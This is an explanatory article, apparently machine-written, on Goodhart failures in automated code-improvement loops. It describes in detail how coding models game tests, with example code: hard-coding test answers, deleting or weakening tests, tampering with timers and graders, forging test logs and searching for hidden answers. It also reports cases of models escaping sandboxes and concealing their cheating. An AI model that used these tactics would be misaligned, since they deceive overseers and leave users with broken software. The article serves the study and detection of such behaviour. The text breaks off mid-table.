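# Goodhart failures in automated code improvement

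## What is automated code improvement, and where does Goodhart's law enter?

In automated code improvement, a computer system repeatedly changes a piece of software and keeps the changes that score better on some measure of quality. A large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code to produce more of both, now usually writes the changes. The practice is older, and researchers in the 2010s already had tools that repaired faulty programs by trying small edits until the tests passed. Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target. It applies here because the system uses a measure, and often nothing else, to decide which changes to keep.

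### The improvement loop

An improvement loop holds one current version of the software, the incumbent. In each round, a proposer, usually a language model, reads the incumbent and often a log of earlier attempts, then writes a changed version, the candidate. The loop evaluates the candidate by running its tests, timing it, or asking a person or another model to grade it. A rule called the gate compares the result with the incumbent's. If the candidate passes, it becomes the incumbent for the next round. Otherwise, the loop discards it. The simplest gate, called greedy, keeps any candidate whose measured score is higher than the incumbent's.

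Many of the scores come from tests. A unit test is a short piece of code that runs one part of a program on a fixed input and compares the output with an expected answer. A test suite is the whole set of tests for a program. In ordinary software work, a developer opens a pull request, which GitHub's *Pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. Colleagues read the change and its automated test results, then approve it or ask for more work. In an improvement loop, the gate replaces some or all of that human judgment.

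Suppose a function should sort a list of numbers in ascending order, but the incumbent version drops repeated numbers. Its suite has three tests, and the proposer can see all of them. One candidate fixes the bug. Another is a lookup table that returns the expected answers for the three test inputs and returns any other list unchanged.

| Input | Expected output | Incumbent | Honest fix | Lookup table |
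|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | pass | pass | pass |
| empty list | empty list | pass | pass | pass |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 2 | fail (1, 2) | pass | pass |
| 9, 7, 8 (not in the suite) | 7, 8, 9 | correct | correct | wrong (9, 7, 8) |

The incumbent scores two out of three, and both candidates score three. A greedy gate would accept whichever of them came first.

### What the loops work on

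Fixing bugs in a repository, the store of a project's code, is the oldest use of automated code improvement. GenProg, an early repair tool, takes a faulty program and a test suite. *ARJA* (2017), a paper on repairing Java programs, explains that the suite needs at least one failing test that triggers the bug and some passing tests that represent the behaviour to keep. GenProg deletes, replaces and inserts statements, builds new variants from those that do best on the tests, and normally stops when one passes them all. Language models now do the same job with far better guesses. For some years a common benchmark for them was SWE-bench Verified, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes as 500 problems drawn from issues (reports and requests filed by users) in 12 open-source Python projects.

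Other loops speed up or extend a program that already works. In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy publicised a loop named autoresearch. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that its agent, a language model that edits files and runs commands unaided, ran 700 experiments in two days on the training code of a small language model. The agent had one file to edit, one metric to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment. It found 20 changes that improved training time, and the same 20 made a larger model train 11% faster, which is some evidence that the gains were real. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), which borrows the template, adds that the evaluation file stays fixed while the agent edits the training file, and that people who scaled up the loop identified the risk of Goodhart failure on the validation metric as its central weakness.

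AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system, keeps a population of programs, whereas autoresearch keeps only the current best. As *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes it, a model writes new code, evaluators score it, and only correct programs near the top of the ranking go back into the pool. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) covers extending software. Agents were given a written specification, some stub code and a visible test suite, and had to build systems ranging from a small data-format parser to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines.

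A loop can also rewrite an agent's own harness, meaning the prompts, tools and rules around a fixed model. The clearest case is AIDE², which Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues ran for eight days (*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, 2026). An outer agent proposes a rewrite of the current research agent's code. The rewritten agent then works on a set of AI research tasks under a fixed budget, and the loop scores its solutions on data the agent never sees. The loop keeps the rewrite only if its average score across the tasks beats the current agent's. The loop accepted seven of 99 proposals, and the average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778.

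*TDAD* (2026), a project on preventing regressions in AI-written code, ran a smaller loop of this type on its own tool. An agent made one change per round. If the unit tests failed, the loop reverted the change. Otherwise it ran 5 to 25 SWE-bench problems, recorded any improvement as the new best, reverted changes that lowered the score and kept those that tied. It accepted 4 changes in 15 rounds, and the share of problems solved rose from 12% to 60%, but the size of the gain is uncertain because the samples were so small.

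### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Writing about British monetary policy in 1975, Charles Goodhart argued that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) starts from this passage. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) credits Strathern with the more familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

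Manheim and Garrabrant define this more precisely. Let G be the true goal and M a measurable proxy for it. Someone who cannot observe G picks a threshold *c* and allows only states of the world in which M is at least *c*. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation breaks the statistical relationship between M and G. A greedy gate fits this scheme almost exactly. The states are versions of a program, and the threshold is the current version's score, which rises with each accepted change. For the sorting function, M is the number of tests passed and G is how reliably the function sorts the lists people actually give it.

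They distinguish four ways for the relationship to break.

In the **regressional** variant, the proxy is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high M also selects for high noise. If true gains and noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances τ² and σ², a candidate with measured gain *m* has an expected true gain of *m* × τ² / (τ² + σ²). When the two variances are equal, half of the measured gain is noise, on average. For example, a loop that times each candidate once on a busy server tends to pick a version that happened to run when the load was low. Any inexact metric has this problem, but it is mild because, under these assumptions, a candidate with a higher score still has a higher expected true gain.

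**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when selection pushes the software into a region where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In human-written code, shorter functions tend to be easier to read, but a loop that keeps rewarding shortness eventually produces dense one-line expressions that are hard to read.

**Causal** Goodhart occurs when the optimiser changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. For example, projects with many tests may have fewer bugs because careful teams write more tests and fewer bugs. A loop that adds tests which check nothing raises the test count without reducing bugs.

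In **adversarial** Goodhart, another agent with its own aims responds to the metric. For example, a model that proposes code changes, and whose training or instructions reward it for passing tests, can write a lookup table of the expected outputs.

The variants often occur together. The lookup table, for example, is also a causal failure, because it sets the score directly without sorting anything. The adversarial result does not require anything like intent. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg, which works by blind variation and selection, on a buggy sorting program. The tests checked only whether the output was in order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because an empty list is never out of order.

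### How a gate can be wrong

A change that raises the proxy without making the software better is a hollow improvement. A gate makes a false acceptance when it keeps a candidate that is no improvement, and a false rejection when it discards a real improvement. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), a study of agents that rewrite their own prompts, also distinguishes accepted changes that merely fail to help from those that do harm. The lookup table does harm, because the buggy incumbent at least sorted every list without repeats.

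| | Gate keeps the candidate | Gate discards the candidate |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate is better** | Correct: the honest fix passes three tests. Right for the wrong reason if those tests would also have passed the lookup table. | False rejection: the honest fix fails a fourth test that requires a particular variable name. |
| **Candidate is no better** | False acceptance: the lookup table passes three tests. | Correct: the lookup table fails a test on 9, 7, 8. Right for the wrong reason if it failed only because the test machine crashed. |

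Being right for the wrong reason matters because a good outcome doesn't show that the next decision will be right. A developer who reviews ten honest fixes that passed the three tests has learned that the proposer was honest ten times, but the tests are as weak as before.

Both errors occur even in test suites that specialists built carefully. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported an audit of the 27.6% of problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that rejected working solutions. The auditors chose the problems for their failure rate, so the figure for the whole benchmark must be lower. In a separate analysis of the harder SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI judged about 30% of the tasks broken. Some had tests so strict that they rejected correct code, and others had tests that incomplete fixes could pass. False rejections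 are harder to notice than false acceptances, because a wrongly accepted change stays in the code, where someone may eventually find it, while a wrongly rejected one is discarded with the other candidates. AIDE² discarded 92 of its 99 proposals and autoresearch kept 20 changes out of 700 experiments, so either could have discarded good changes without anyone noticing.

Whether a candidate is better depends on what the developer wants, and scores at the time may not capture all of it. For example, *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) tested an agent that had four overlapping written safeguards against using other people's login credentials, with a loop that proposed deleting them. In one run of the loop, the gate accepted three deletions in a row. Measured harm stayed low, at 2.5% of runs, because the remaining safeguard still worked. A weaker model in the same harness misused credentials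 in 57.5% of runs.

### One run and hundreds of runs

The test suite cannot distinguish the honest fix of the sorting function from the lookup table, because both programs give the same outputs for its three inputs. Running the suite again gives three out of three again. Telling the programs apart requires something outside the suite, such as reading the code or testing another list like 9, 7, 8. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that a passed test validates software under particular conditions, and that showing an agent has improved requires matched tasks it has not worked on.

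The weakness may never cause harm if an honest proposer makes only one change, but the risk grows with repetition. Suppose each round has an independent 1% chance that the proposer writes a shortcut that raises the score. The chance of at least one shortcut after *n* rounds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 1% after one round, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300. The gate accepts every such shortcut because it requires only a higher score.

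The greater harm from accepting the lookup table comes later, when it blocks a correct fix. The lookup table passes all three tests, so a correct fix can only tie its score, and a greedy gate rejects ties. These false rejections continue until someone adds a test that the lookup table fails. A gate that accepts ties, as TDAD's does, would let the correct fix in, but it would also let a lookup table replace a correct fix.

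Chance errors compound in the same way. Srikanth and colleagues warn that a rewrite that wins because of noise becomes the base for all later rounds, so one unlucky comparison can derail the search. ZayxShawn similarly objects that agents apply the "keep it if the score went up" rule hundreds of times to the same noisy estimate.

There is direct evidence that the gap can widen as a run gets longer. In an earlier study that *SpecBench* reprints as an appendix, Zhao and colleagues had agents optimise 43 GPU kernels, small routines that run on graphics processors. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran in isolation, and the researchers then tested the kernels in full training workloads. The share of tasks with a speedup in isolation but not in real training rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. The researchers suggest that the early steps use up most of the legitimate gains, and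 that the search then increasingly selects changes that exploit the proxy.

Longer loops do not always drift this way. Srikanth and colleagues ran a similar kernel test on successive AIDE² agents and found that the rate of reward hacking (scoring well in a way the designer did not intend) fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the last one accepted. The loop's grade did not reward this drop, although it was based on data hidden from the agents. The test covered only 38 pairs of kernel and training workload, and the researchers could not say which rewrites lowered the rate.

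## How can code pass its tests without doing the job?

A test suite constrains a program's behaviour only on the inputs it contains, so a program can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs. The lookup table for the sorting function is a crude example. Programs can also pass in subtler ways, some of which involve no attempt to cheat. Researchers first measured the problem in the 2010s, in program repair tools that had little information beyond test results.

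### Program repair before language models

GenProg's developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in real C programs. Two similar tools, RSRepair (which tries random edits) and AE, seemed to do as well. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, re-examined the patches. They checked whether each patch was plausible, meaning that the patched program gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and whether it was correct, meaning that it removed the defect. For comparison, they built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It deletes a line or block, forces a condition to be always true or always false, or makes a function return early.

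| Tool | Defects reported as fixed | Defects with a plausible patch | Defects with a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | none (new tool) | 27 | 3 | all, by design |

Faulty test scripts caused the drop from reported to plausible fixes. Some checked only that the program finished with exit code 0, the usual signal for "no error", and ignored its output, so a patch that made the program stop early could pass.

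Most of the plausible patches were deletions. Suppose a block of code crashes on one input and does something useful on others. If no test covers the useful part, deleting the block makes the failing test pass without making any other test fail. Some of these deletions removed protective checks and so introduced buffer overflows, a common security hole. Kali matched the other tools although it could only remove functionality. It found passing patches for 27 defects, but deletion was the correct fix for 3, so the number of defects with a passing patch was a poor measure of repair ability.

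Qi and colleagues then corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed each bad patch, and ran GenProg again on those defects, but it produced no patches. The stronger tests kept GenProg from accepting bad patches but did not help it find correct ones. One likely reason is that GenProg's edits could rarely express a correct fix. Another is that most defects had a single failing test, so the search got no partial credit for coming closer to a fix. In addition, 36 of the benchmark's 105 "defects" were deliberate changes in functionality, with no bug to fix.

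Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, measured the weakness under more controlled conditions. They collected 998 buggy programs written by students in a first programming course for six small exercises, such as finding the median of three numbers. Each exercise had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one from the specification, and the researchers generated the other, mostly by machine, to exercise every branch of a reference solution. GenProg and RSRepair (there called TrpAutoRepair) repaired the programs using one suite, and the researchers tested the results on the other. A patch overfits, in the machine-learning sense, if it passes the suite used for the repair but fails part of the other.

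The tools were unlikely to raise the share of independent tests that a program passed. On programs that already passed most tests, they broke behaviour about as often as they fixed it. Test suites that covered more of the code led to better patches, as did suites that a person wrote from the requirements.

The students' own fixes overfitted too, and the tools did no worse. The course's grading system had shown students only how many tests they passed, not the test cases, so they could not have copied the expected answers. Code can therefore overfit even when whoever writes it cannot see the tests and is not trying to exploit them. The reference solutions had only 13 to 24 lines, so the rates may not apply to large projects.

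Later tools had the same problem. *E-APR* (2020), a study of repair tools, cites an analysis of more than 67,000 patches that passed their tests. Only 900 were correct, and they covered just 20 bugs. A bad patch is still useful, because a deletion that passes the tests shows developers behaviour that no test checks.

### Code that fits only the tested inputs

Language models have routes to a high score that GenProg lacked, because they can read the tests, the scoring code and sometimes the internet. The nearest to honest work is code that attempts the whole task and succeeds only on the kind of input that the tests contain. In this version of the sorting function, the program walks along the list and swaps neighbours that are out of order, and it does so exactly twice:

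```python
def sort_list(xs):
    xs = list(xs)
    for _ in range(2):              # two walks, whatever the length
        for i in range(len(xs) - 1):
            if xs[i] > xs[i + 1]:
                xs[i], xs[i + 1] = xs[i + 1], xs[i]
    return xs
```

Two walks through the list are enough to sort up to three items, so the code passes all three tests. It also sorts 9, 7, 8, the extra list that the lookup table failed on. But it turns 4, 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3, 4.

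A tired programmer could write this by accident. The code doesn't refer to the tests, but it works only up to the limit of what the suite covers and fails beyond it. A reviewer who tries longer lists will find the problem at once. GenProg's deletions leave a similar pattern, since they remove only behaviour that the tests don't cover.

### Special cases for known inputs

A proposer that can see the tests can also write the answers into the program. The lookup table did this for every input. A more economical candidate does it only for the test that fails:

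```python
def sort_list(xs):
    if xs == [2, 2, 1]:
        return [1, 2, 2]
    return old_sort(xs)             # the incumbent, which drops repeats
```

This candidate passes all three tests but leaves the bug in place for every other list with repeats. The improvement is hollow but does no immediate harm, because the output for all other lists is unchanged. The candidate sorts 9, 7, 8 correctly because the incumbent could already handle lists without repeats. Only a new test with a repeated number, such as 5, 5, 4, would expose the bug. The trick also works at much larger scale. *SpecBench* reports a "compiler" that was really a lookup table.

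The trace is a value that appears in both the source code and the test suite, which a reviewer or a simple search can find. It isn't proof, because good programs also contain special cases. A sorting function may treat the empty list separately, and a payroll program has to contain the actual tax thresholds. The value is suspicious when it has no reason to be there apart from the test, as in the candidate above, because no specification would single out the list 2, 2, 1.

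### Edited or deleted tests

A proposer that can write to the test files can leave the program alone and change the test. A deleted test cannot fail, so if the gate asks only whether all remaining tests pass, deletion is as good as a fix. Weakening a test is less conspicuous:

```python
# before
assert sort_list([2, 2, 1]) == [1, 2, 2]
# after
assert len(sort_list([2, 2, 1])) > 0
```

The incumbent returns 1, 2 for this input, which is wrong, but it now passes because the output is not empty. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) quotes a developer whose assistant "just casually deleted my test file" when the tests failed.

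Editing the tests leaves the clearest trace, because the test file appears in the diff, the line-by-line record of what a change alters. A gate that checks only the score will miss the edit. Counting the tests that ran reveals a deleted test, but a weakened test still runs, so the gate has to compare the test file before and after the change to detect it.

A rule about test files is harder to write than it looks. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system from Sakana AI and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia, a coding agent repeatedly rewrites its own program and the system scores each new version on benchmarks. *Darwin Godel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists the changes that led to the system's best agent on SWE-bench. In one of them, the agent added a check on its own work. If a patch is empty or changes only test files, the agent discards it and tries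 again, up to three attempts in all.

The agent also wrote examples to test the check, including a patch that changes a source file and adds the meaningless line `assert 1 == 1` to a test file. The check accepts this patch, and it would also accept one that changed a single source line and removed most of a test's assertions. Banning all test edits would close that gap but would also reject some good patches, because a legitimate change in what a function should do often makes the old test wrong.

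### Interference with the scoring or timing code

Around the tests there is a further layer of code that runs the candidate, times it and records the result. In outline, a gate for speed looks like this:

```python
start = clock()
answer = candidate(task)
seconds = clock() - start
accept = check(answer) and seconds < best
```

Only the second line should depend on the candidate. If all four lines run in one program with the same permissions, the candidate's code may be able to alter `clock` or `check`, which would make the numbers the gate compares meaningless.

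In June 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published cases of this from its own tests, including RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. *ImpossibleBench* describes one in which OpenAI's o3 model replaced the function that reads the time so that the scoring code recorded a false result. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, reports that METR also found o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet altering graders while they ran and inspecting the program that was calling their code. On some RE-Bench tasks where the model could see the scoring function, this happened in every run.

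In February 2025 Sakana AI announced a system that used language models to write faster CUDA kernels, which are GPU programs for Nvidia chips. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over the standard versions in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that some of the kernels were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. An outside reader spotted the problem by examining the published kernels.

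A flawed correctness check is especially harmful when candidates are ranked by speed. If candidates can pass the check without doing the computation, the one that computes least is also the fastest, so broken code rises to the top of the ranking. The first sign is the size of the speedup. A hundredfold speedup over code that specialists have tuned for years is a reason to rerun the kernel with a separate timer and checker.

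Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* describes two more cases from the system of that name. In the first, an agent was supposed to run its unit tests but instead wrote a log that looked as if they had run and passed. The log became part of the text the agent worked from, and in later steps the agent proceeded as if its changes had passed. This had the same effect as a forged result, though it may have been more an error than a deception. Language models often produce text in the expected form even when the event it describes never happened.

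The developers then asked the system to fix this habit. They wrote a function that detected invented tool use from special markers in the agent's logs, and they asked the system to improve its score on that function. Many of the resulting versions did address the problem. Others removed the markers, against an explicit instruction, and one of those got a perfect score, because without the markers the detector reported success whether or not the agent had invented anything. This is a very pure case of causal Goodhart, because the change affected the measurement but not the behaviour. The developers caught it by reading the recorded history of changes. The score alone would have ranked the version that removed the markers above versions that had partly fixed the problem.

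The flaws that make such interference possible are common. A team at Berkeley wrote an agent solely to exploit the scoring of eight well-known AI benchmarks. Buntz reports that it scored 100% on six of them, about 98% on another and 73% on the last, without solving a single task. The result shows weaknesses in how the benchmarks were built, but not how often ordinary models would exploit them. That rate varies widely by model. In a 2026 benchmark by the company Gray Swan, it ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to double figures for several other models, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*.

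### Retrieval of an existing answer

The method furthest from the intended work is to copy an existing solution. Many coding tasks come from real projects where somebody has already fixed the bug, and the fix may be in the project's history, on a public website or in the evaluation's own files.

Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (2026) describes how the company caught its own model doing this. While specialised versions of the model were being trained as teachers for the final one, the model looked for final answers in a repository's git history, which records every past change. It also searched GitHub, PyPI and Hugging Face, where people publish code and models. The developers were more surprised that the model worked out it was running in a sandbox, a closed test environment. They suggest that the behaviour only looks emergent and may come from similar patterns in the training data. They tightened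 the sandboxes and state that all their published results come from sealed environments. The account deserves some trust because a company has little reason to invent such a story about its own product, but it leaves the cause open.

Sealing the environment keeps the answer out, but models still search for it. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave leading models unseen problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak, and nearly every model tried to recover it. The models first searched the repository's history, then more obscure parts of the machine where they might find a newer copy of the code or the hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems. If models search for answers mainly when honest work fails, they should do so more often in a long improvement loop as the easy gains run out. Doan and Anderson, in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to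 Cheat Sounds Alarm*, reported a more extreme case from July 2026, in which OpenAI models under evaluation broke out of their sandbox and hacked the company Hugging Face in search of test answers.

Recalling an answer from memory leaves almost no trace, whereas searching for one shows up in the record of commands and network requests. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, to find weaknesses that testers had planted in open-source code. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Sometimes the recalled code gave the model an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made. Cutting off internet access does not prevent this, and the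 only sign is text that matches the original too closely.

Retrieval differs from the other forms in that the resulting code may be good. If a loop is repairing an application and the proposer copies the project's own later fix, the users get a working program, and accepting it is correct. Retrieval becomes a problem when the score is meant to measure the proposer. A loop that rewrites an agent harness, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, may keep a version that is better at finding published answers but no better at solving problems, so the gain disappears on bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

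The resulting uncertainty can be large. In 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in human working time. But the model exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR counted the runs in which it did this, and METR considered none of the figures reliable.

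### Telling gaming from honest mistakes

When a gate accepts a change that passes the tests without doing the job, the harm to the software is the same whether the proposer gamed the tests or made a mistake. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word "cheating" in its evaluations without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. The cause does affect what the developer should do next. If honest code overfitted a thin test suite, more tests will probably help. If the proposer wrote code to pass the tests, it may do the same with new ones, so the developer has to hide the tests from it or protect the scoring code. The developer should also recheck the changes the gate has already accepted from that proposer.

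Each kind of trace supports a charge of gaming to a different degree:

| Evidence | How far it points to gaming | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Code fails on fresh inputs | Weakly | Honest code also overfits, as the students' programs did |
| Source code contains values from the tests | Strongly, if the general logic is missing | The specification really has a special case there |
| Test files changed | Strongly, if the task gave no reason to change them | The intended behaviour changed and the old test was out of date |
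| Scoring or timing code changed | Very strongly | The agent's job included repairing the evaluation |
| Log shows a search for the fix or the hidden tests | Strongly, if the rules forbade it | Developers often read a project's history to understand a bug |
| Written reasoning contains a plan to fool the check | Very strongly | The model considered the plan and then did the work properly |

Fresh tests are the usual remedy for a weak suite, but they can't show whether wrong code was written to pass the original test. They would show that the two-pass sort and the special case for 2, 2, 1 are both wrong, but it takes a few seconds of reading the code to see that the special case was written for the test. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily hard-code the test cases or edit the test files. The researchers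 then compared three detectors with human review: held-out tests, a language model that judges the solution, and a check for edited test files. The language model was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests added very little. Ambiguous cases remain a problem, and the two-pass sort is one of them because nothing in the code shows why its author stopped at two passes.

A model's written reasoning can be the most direct evidence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes a model's plan to make a verification step worthless: "We can circumvent verify to always return true." Such a passage makes an honest mistake unlikely, but its absence proves little. AISI ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks and caught all five cheating, as Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then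 fail to admit it* (2026) reported. Often the models had written no reasoning about the step in question. Some considered whether an action counted as cheating and then took it. When asked afterwards, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

An accidental exploit can also become a habit during training. IBM Research, in *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, describes experiments in which models that could grade themselves found an exploit by chance, were rewarded for it and then used it more and more. The first use was arguably a mistake and the later ones were a learned strategy, but no single run would show which was which. Repetition across unrelated tasks is therefore better evidence of a learned strategy than any one program.

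Developers can also make evidence of misconduct clearer by stating in advance what is off limits. When Irregular first tested GLM-5.3, the model broke no instruction by using remembered code, so this was hard to call misconduct. In a separate test, the researchers forbade the model to output code from memory, but it repeatedly reproduced such code word for word and used it to reach correct answers.

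## How often do coding models game tests, and why?

Measured rates of test gaming range from 0% to 100%, and a single model's rate can be near either extreme depending on the evaluation. A rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how the researchers set up the tasks and what they counted as gaming.

### Tasks that no honest program can pass

A passing score doesn't show whether a model gamed the tests, since an honest fix and a lookup table can both pass. *ImpossibleBench*, a benchmark published by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini in October 2025, removes this ambiguity by altering tests so that they contradict the specification. For example, the specification might require a function to sort numbers in ascending order, while the altered test expects 1, 3, 2 for the input 3, 1, 2. A correct function fails this test, so any program that passes the whole suite has violated the specification.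 The researchers call this a one-off change. In a conflicting change, they keep the original test and add a copy that expects a different answer, so no ordinary function can pass both.

They used a language model to alter 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of self-contained algorithmic exercises, and 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified. For the SWE-bench problems, they ran the altered tests on the project's original fix and on an empty patch, and dropped any problem where either one passed.

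The prompt told the models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. The models could still read and edit the test files and resubmit after a failure. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, compared with 49% of the conflicting tasks for OpenAI's o3 and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, where it worked on a single function and had no tools. Part of that difference may come from the tools, because the models gamed SWE-bench tests more when they had a fuller set of tools.

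Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models also wrote special cases, returned objects that count as equal to anything, or counted calls so that the same input produced two different answers. The researchers then varied the conditions on the conflicting tasks:

| Change | Effect on gaming | Effect on the original, solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest prompt instead of a loose one (LiveCodeBench) | GPT-5 fell from over 85% to 1%, o3 from over 85% to 33% | No significant change |
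| Strict prompt instead of a loose one (SWE-bench) | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54%, Opus 4.1 from 55% to 50% | Not compared |
| Hidden tests | Fell to near zero | Fewer solved |
| Read-only tests | Edits stopped, special cases and trick objects remained | Success recovered |
| Option to stop and flag the task for a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, Opus 4.1 changed much less | Slightly fewer solved |
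| One submission instead of several | Average fell from 38% to 33% | Average fell from 83% to 80% |

The loose prompts banned edits to the tests but did not include instructions for handling a wrong test. The strictest prompt gave the model the option to stop, which almost eliminated GPT-5's gaming on small problems. Much of that gaming therefore probably came from unclear instructions about what the user wanted. The same option helped far less on SWE-bench. A small change to an improvement loop could similarly let the proposer end a round without a candidate, since a proposer that must always submit one can only submit something bad once it runs out of honest ideas.

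The researchers also had language models read the transcripts and look for gaming. These monitors caught 86–89% of the cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one missed case, a model followed the altered test and justified this as "backward compatibility".

### Gaming when honest work would succeed

Developers have since replaced every model in that study, and impossible tasks are unusual because most rounds of a loop offer some honest way forward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek on jobs that a model could finish honestly but that also contained a shortcut. One job was to extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. In one run, o3 listed the folder, found the grader's file of precomputed answers, and copied them in two steps. The copied answer was correct, so a correctness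 score could not reveal the shortcut. Thaman therefore scored gaming separately, using a program that searched the record of commands and file accesses for forbidden actions.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had a gaming rate of 0%, o3 had 11.8%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest at 13.9%. Each model was tested on only ten instances of each of four kinds of job, so small differences between models mean little. Thaman then made the honest work harder without changing the shortcuts. The typical honest solution grew from 12 tool calls to 23, and the gaming rate rose for all 13 models. It rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.2% for Opus 4.5.

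Gaming also rose sharply in chains of five steps when each step needed the output of the one before. At the fifth step, the grader starts using data that the agent cannot see, so the agent can no longer check its own result. Protecting the grader's files and tightening its checks cut the average gaming rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed about as many jobs as before.

Nearly every model searched for an existing fix in Gui's experiment, which used newer models and 20 real repairs from the Linux kernel, the video tool FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui chose tasks that models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. Each model tried each task three times and could read the code but not change it. At least one model looked for an existing fix on every task except two of the easiest, which were correcting an email address in a copyright header and adding a file-type label to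 an image format.

Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran as a baseline, triggered the detector on one task out of 20. It had inspected the installed packages while repairing a build failure, which Gui regards as ordinary engineering. The other eight models, all from Chinese developers, did much worse, although some of their flagged actions may also have been ordinary engineering. Gui's most severe category includes listing the system's library folders, which programmers do for many innocent reasons. Gui did not test any OpenAI or Google models.

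### Shortcuts that researchers plant

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, tested nine agents on ten kinds of work, from mathematics to board games. Each task made clear that the user expected independent work. In most of them, the researchers also planted a clue that led to an existing answer. Agents could notice the clue, but using it counted as cheating. In one task, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who was assessing its ability. After seven failed designs, it found a colleague's submission, wrote that it should not look at the file, and opened it in the next command.

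Averaged over the ten categories, the rates ran from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. The results were very different in the software engineering category, where the agent had to fix a bug in a repository whose history contained the fix, and the researchers checked whether it looked for that fix. Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never did, although GPT-6 Sol averaged 72% overall. DeepSeek V4 Pro did on 68% of tasks.

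Gray Swan (2026) released its benchmark in December. TechRadar reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate across 25 scenarios, at 0.8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. At the other end of the ranking, Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan funds its public tests itself but also does private evaluations for AI labs.

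Even the lowest of these rates matters in a long loop, because the chance of at least one gamed change grows with every round. Over 100 independent rounds that each offer a shortcut, that chance is 55% at a rate of 0.8% and 98% at a rate of 4.1%.

### Why one model family gets such different scores

Some families are near the bottom of one benchmark and near the middle of another:

| Family | CheatBench, all categories | CheatBench, software engineering | Gray Swan |
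|---|---|---|---|
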